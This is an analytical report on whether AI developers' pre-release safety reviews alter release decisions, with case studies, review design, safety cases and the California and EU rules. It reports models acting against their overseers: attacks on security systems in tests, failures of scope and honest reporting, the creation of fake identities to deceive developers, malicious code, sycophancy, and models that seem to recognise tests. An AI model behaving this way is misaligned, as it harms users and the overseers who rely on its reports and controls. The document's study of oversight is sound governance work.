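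Amodei was open about having a political aim. In the same essay, written a few weeks after midterm elections in which a backlash against AI had played a large part, he favoured legislation that could impose pauses in training. He also hoped that Anthropic's example would push other developers to act. Anthropic therefore had a reason to announce a pause prominently, and perhaps to make it longer than the classifiers required. This doesn't make the delay insincere, because other developers would be persuaded only by an example that involved some sacrifice.

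People have suspected financial motives behind Anthropic's calls for caution before. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had asked the whole industry to slow down only days after reportedly filing to sell shares to the public. A financial motive is a less convincing explanation for the November delay. Anthropic went public on November 19, so the delay came too late to help sell the new shares and was more likely to worry the people who had just bought them. However, a delay over the end-of-year holidays may cost less than one at a busier time.

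Anthropic's decision in January should help show whether the standard affects releases. If Anthropic releases the models with measurably better classifiers, or extends the delay because the classifiers haven't improved enough, that would suggest it does. If Anthropic releases the models on schedule and publishes nothing about the classifiers, outsiders will have only the essay as evidence.

### The decisions that outsiders can see

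Almost everything known about these cases comes from the companies, and they publish the least about the models they hold back. OpenAI's framework commits it to publishing test results for major deployments, but a model it never deploys needs no system card. The public therefore has a long report on GPT-6 Astra, but only a few remarks from Jain and some press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra, where the review seems to have had its largest effect.

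In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's cancellation but pointed out that the company hadn't explained what it meant by staying within scope. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one making it.

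A detailed system card can still change after the release decision. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of alignment to explain that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove a model reliable in other settings. One of the relevant tests used traps based on the Hugging Face incident to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but a model may behave better in what looks like a test than it would in real use.

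The known cases are also a biased sample. A company has good reason to announce a costly delay, which makes it look responsible, and little reason to announce that it overruled its safety staff. The GPT-4o case became known because millions of people were using the update. If testers have similar doubts about a model whose faults are harder to notice, people outside the company may never hear of those doubts. The sample also leaves out models that companies drop or redesign early because they expect a bad review. The disclosed cases therefore can't be used to calculate how often release reviews change decisions.

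Outsiders may soon be able to check whether a criterion existed before the decision that a company credits to it, which is the main thing missing from the evidence below. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, work inside the company. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR and two others access to its models similar to that of its employees.

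| Case | Criterion | Decision | Strength of evidence that the review changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None for sycophancy, and testers' doubts couldn't block | Launched, then withdrawn within days | Strong evidence that it changed nothing before launch |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with making weapons, a threshold in Anthropic's policy | Released with stricter safeguards | Fairly strong for the safeguards, because Sonnet 4 came out the same day without them |
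| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability, judged outside the policy | Access for selected organisations only | Weak for the policy, which Anthropic says didn't require it, though testing may have helped |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework | Parts of development delayed, then released with limited cyber access | Moderate, because OpenAI credits the framework but the Hugging Face incident is a rival cause |
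| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests of staying in scope and honest reporting | Not released | Fairly strong for the tests, weaker for the written promise to block |
| Anthropic's new models, November 2026 | Quality of misuse classifiers | General release delayed by at least six weeks | Moderate to weak, because it rests on an essay that gives no test result or target |

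## Designing and testing a release review that can alter a release

OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on tests that could block a release. How a developer sets up its review may therefore affect what it releases. There seem to be no trials of release reviews, so most of the evidence on how to design one comes from hospitals, courts and restaurant kitchens.

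### A few blocking criteria or a total score

If a few criteria can each block a release, a model's good coding results can't make up for bad results on honesty. The best evidence for keeping these criteria few comes from King County, where inspectors cited a familiar rule more often once the county called it critical. The checklist alone had no detectable effect. Ho and colleagues concluded that the benefits of checklists probably come from concentrating on the highest risks.

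This probably applies to AI developers too, since safety staff also have limited time. But the finding is based on one item, and an inspector gives up very little by issuing a citation. Calling a test critical may get executives to look at the result without making them willing to give up a launch because of it.

Blocking criteria also produce false alarms. Suppose each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. With *n* blocking tests, the chance that a safe model fails at least one is

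1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with three tests and 40% with ten. Staff who see many false alarms will start asking for exceptions. A developer can reduce the problem by using a formula to combine the test results for each danger into one estimate, an approach Dawes's evidence supports, and blocking release only on that estimate.

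### Before or after the launch date is set

If a developer discovers a week before launch that its training has rewarded flattery, it can add a warning or adjust the model's instructions, but it can't retrain the model in time. The *PLOS ONE* researchers were in much the same position, because they received the checklist after their experiments were over.

A launch date also makes a release harder to stop. Jackson points out that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra just before DevDay, its developer conference, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI still stopped the launch, so a late review can work, but an earlier one would have faced less pressure to proceed.

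An early review can miss dangerous abilities that a model gains in later training. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by requiring developers of the most advanced models to run lighter tests at chosen points during development and complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. This takes more staff time than a single review, but it seems worthwhile for a model that takes months to train.

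### A reviewer who can stop the launch

Swedish surgical teams noticed late antibiotics but rarely delayed the operation, because nobody on the team could make the surgeon wait. The comparison of two American departments also suggests that a reviewer's power matters. The department with a strong privacy officer wrote much more thorough assessments, though it also had other advantages. These findings probably carry over to AI companies, where safety staff often advise people who outrank them. A delayed launch costs far more than a delayed operation, so a reviewer without authority may have even less influence there.

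The EU code calls for large developers to have a senior executive who isn't responsible for research or products monitor risks. But it leaves managing those risks to executives such as the head of research or product, and it doesn't give the independent executive a veto.

A reviewer with a veto may use it too often, because people are likely to blame them for approving a disastrous release but not for delaying a good one. Judges facing re-election behaved somewhat similarly, detaining more high-risk defendants just before the vote. A company can also make the veto ineffective by appointing a reviewer who never says no.

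One compromise is to let the reviewer hold a release unless the chief executive overrules them in writing and sends the reasons to the board. The reasons would have to be detailed, because Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation with a couple of words on the phone, and often did.

### Thresholds and unexpected problems

If thresholds are fixed in advance, managers can't choose a standard to suit the result, as some developers have done with fairness measures. The EU code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk and add a safety margin for errors, such as testers failing to bring out everything a model can do.

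Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If past tests have underestimated models by up to 10 percentage points, the developer should set the limit at 40%. A model that scores 43% then fails, although its score is below 50%.

Fixed thresholds can be wrong or missing. Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, so it had to rely on judgement. A developer could let staff tighten a standard at any time but loosen it only for later models. That would allow staff to use judgement without letting anyone lower the standard for a model that has just failed.

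The GPT-4o testers had a different problem, which was that no item covered what bothered them. A box for "other concerns" probably wouldn't have helped much, because people can leave it empty without thinking, and general advice to avoid bias did not improve medical students' diagnoses. Direct questions seem more promising, since nearly all the practitioners in Boyd's experiment had named an ethical problem by the end of the interview. That experiment is weak evidence about release reviews, because its participants had no product to launch.

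The EU code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted. This will produce some vague worries, many of them mistaken. If any worry could stop a launch, anyone who disliked a model could block it. A developer could instead give staff a fixed period, perhaps three days, to design and run a test for each recorded doubt. In April 2025 that might have given OpenAI the sycophancy test it lacked, though the company would still have had to act on the result.

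### Safety cases

Google DeepMind requires a kind of argument called a safety case once a model reaches one of the company's thresholds. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model won't significantly help amateurs build a biological weapon". The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and states what it has assumed. On a checklist, the developer might have to state whether it tested its safeguards, but in a safety case it has to explain why the test results mean the safeguards are good enough.

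The difference matters most when several safeguards have to work together. Suppose a model has three, each of which stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that get past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. If the same trick defeats all three, one attack in ten succeeds. A checklist with three ticks would look identical in both situations. A good safety case would state the assumption of independence, so that a critic could try to find a trick that works on everything.

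The EU code requires developers to write a report on each model that includes something close to a safety case (Samwald et al.). The report must give a detailed justification for accepting the risks and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. For example, a developer whose justification assumed that attackers couldn't retrain the model would have to revisit it if someone stole the model.

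Safety cases can become paperwork too, and a better format doesn't help much if the people using it already know what conclusion they want. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the accident (2009) found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because Nimrods had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as a box-ticking exercise.

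Snap's fifth privacy assessment was far better reasoned than the first four, but the product changed only a little. A safety case is likely to have more effect if someone other than its author gets time, access to the model and some reward for finding the weakest step in its argument. Even then, readers may be unable to follow the argument if it is very long.

### What California and the EU require

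California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and the EU's rules both build on developers' own safety frameworks. The table compares SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), with the EU code and the law behind it, the AI Act.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered by the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
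| What they publish | Their framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
| What they give officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and reports of critical incidents | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |
| What they must follow | Their own framework | The Act, with the code as a voluntary way to comply |
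| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials stop a release? | Not under SB 53 | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, which makes its promises enforceable but also gives it a reason to promise less. The law requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches thresholds and outside assessment, but it doesn't set any thresholds or require an outside assessor to approve a model. A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

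An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, earlier proposals would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI.

The maximum fine, $1 million, is small for the companies involved. Even for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, it is about 17 hours' revenue, and for one with $20 billion it is less than half an hour's. Publicity and the law's protection for employees who report dangers may matter more.

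The EU code has a blocking criterion because developers who sign it promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. But AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) points out that the companies define what is acceptable, and that the code doesn't cover models used only inside a company. SB 53 covers internal use but only requires companies to assess and report the risks.

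The AI Act provides the power to stop a release in the EU. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and that the Commission can evaluate models before release. A spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that incidents at AI labs were the first test of the rules.

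Developers don't need permission to launch a model. Under the code, they send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day the model goes on the market. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it gets an interim version. Officials who rely on the report will therefore usually be deciding whether to withdraw a model that people are already using.

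Developers can also adopt the right wording without changing how they make decisions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on both the code and SB 53, combines sample language with placeholders for a developer to fill in. METR warns that its example may not comply fully and isn't state of the art. A regulator who receives a well-written framework still has to check whether the developer follows it.

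### Who should decide?

Developers know their models best and can act fastest. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview though no law or written policy required it. A government office would probably have struggled to do either.

But developers also make money from releases. Jackson calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company for decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a competitor may see its delay as an opportunity. Outsiders also can't correct a bad decision that a company doesn't disclose, and Jackson writes that OpenAI seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

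Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer's tests miss. GPT-6 Astra avoided all the traps that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face break-in, but the UK's AI Security Institute later found that in its own simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These included creating fake identities to deceive developers and delivering malicious code to open-source projects. The tests were different, and the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so neither result refutes the other. But the institute published its findings 25 days after OpenAI released the model, and it had no power to stop the release.

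Many experts think earlier outside checks are practical. In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), at least 91% of respondents considered each proposed measure technically feasible, including independent audits before release. However, only 7.9% of the experts came from industry, and showing that a measure is feasible falls far short of showing that it is effective.

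An evaluator with a veto would also need protection from the developer it evaluates. If developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, they might look for lenient ones, as companies could if they chose their own ESG raters. Evaluators might disagree with one another as much as ESG raters do.

A government can give its evaluators legal powers and doesn't depend on a developer for income, but it may lack the staff to use those powers. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the code had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit. In their statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds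 of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

Governments also have their own motives. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic over Fable showed that a model can go offline for reasons outsiders find hard to assess. Officials may also be too cautious, because voters notice a disaster more readily than a useful product that never appeared.

The case for letting someone other than the developer stop a release seems strong for the most dangerous models, which may harm people who never chose to use them. It is weaker for problems with a chatbot's tone, which a company can correct in days. If the state had that power, officials wouldn't have to do all the testing. They could rely on outside evaluators and still make the final decision.

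### How to measure decision change

A developer doesn't have to wait for this dispute to end before finding out whether its own review works. It could start by recording what it intends to do:

1. Before anyone sees the safety results, the executive in charge writes down whether they would release the model, when, to whom and with what safeguards.
2. Someone outside the product team keeps the dated note.
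3. After the review, a third person compares the note with the final decision and records each difference and the reason for it.

The EU code requires developers to describe how they decided to proceed, but not what they had planned beforehand.

The note won't show changes that staff made earlier because they expected the review, so the executive should write another when development starts. An executive who wants the review to look useful could also write down a reckless plan and then abandon it. Other events may also intervene, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

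To control for outside events, the developer could randomly assign staff from the same pool to two panels. Both panels would get the same description of the model and the same news, but only one would see the safety results. The difference between their votes would estimate the effect of the results. The panel that didn't see the results would have no say in the real decision.

A developer can also test the review by planting known faults. Someone outside the review might include results from a test run on the wrong version of the model, or remove a safeguard from a copy that will never be released. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. The developer should also record what reviewers do after finding a fault, because if they approve the model anyway, the review hasn't changed the decision.

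Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones because they are limited to faults that somebody thought of. Reviewers who expect faults may also become too suspicious. Including some clean files would show how often they raise false alarms. The person who planted the faults must be able to remove them all before a real launch.

Ho and colleagues suggest a third method, which is to introduce checklist items in random order. A developer with 12 new items might add three at random each quarter. Meanwhile, independent testers would look for all 12 kinds of problem in every model. If reviewers act on a kind of problem more often once its item is on the list, the item is probably the reason. The developer could also schedule training separately to see whether items work without it.

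This method needs only one organisation, whereas most randomised trials need many. But adding one checklist item may make reviewers more alert to related problems, which would hide some of the effect. A developer also shouldn't delay an item on biological weapons for an experiment, so the method suits less dangerous problems, such as flattery or inaccurate reports of completed work.

### How many reviews are enough?

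Frontier developers hold few major release reviews, so they can easily mistake luck for evidence. If a review changes a share *p* of decisions, and each decision is independent, the chance of seeing no changes in 12 reviews is

(1 − *p*)¹²

| True share of decisions changed | Chance of no changes in 12 reviews |
|---|---|
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 30% | 1% |

A review that changes one decision in ten would therefore look useless more than a quarter of the time. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with no changes, at 95% confidence, we solve

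(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.22. After 12 reviews without a change, the true rate could still be as high as 22%. The developer would need 59 such reviews in a row to bring that limit down to 5%.

One change in 12 reviews isn't very informative either. The estimated rate of change is about 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38%. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every change and that successive models don't share the same problems. If they do, 12 reviews provide even less information.

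Comparing two kinds of review takes even longer. Suppose an advisory panel changes 10% of decisions and a panel with a veto changes 30%. A developer would need about 62 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12 reviews a year, that would take more than ten years, and both the models and the reviews would change greatly in that time.

Planted faults and random items produce results faster because each review can provide several observations. Developers could also pool their records if they agreed in advance on what counts as a change. Otherwise, a company that wanted to look careful could count every reworded warning as a change, and its reviewers would soon learn to request more rewording.
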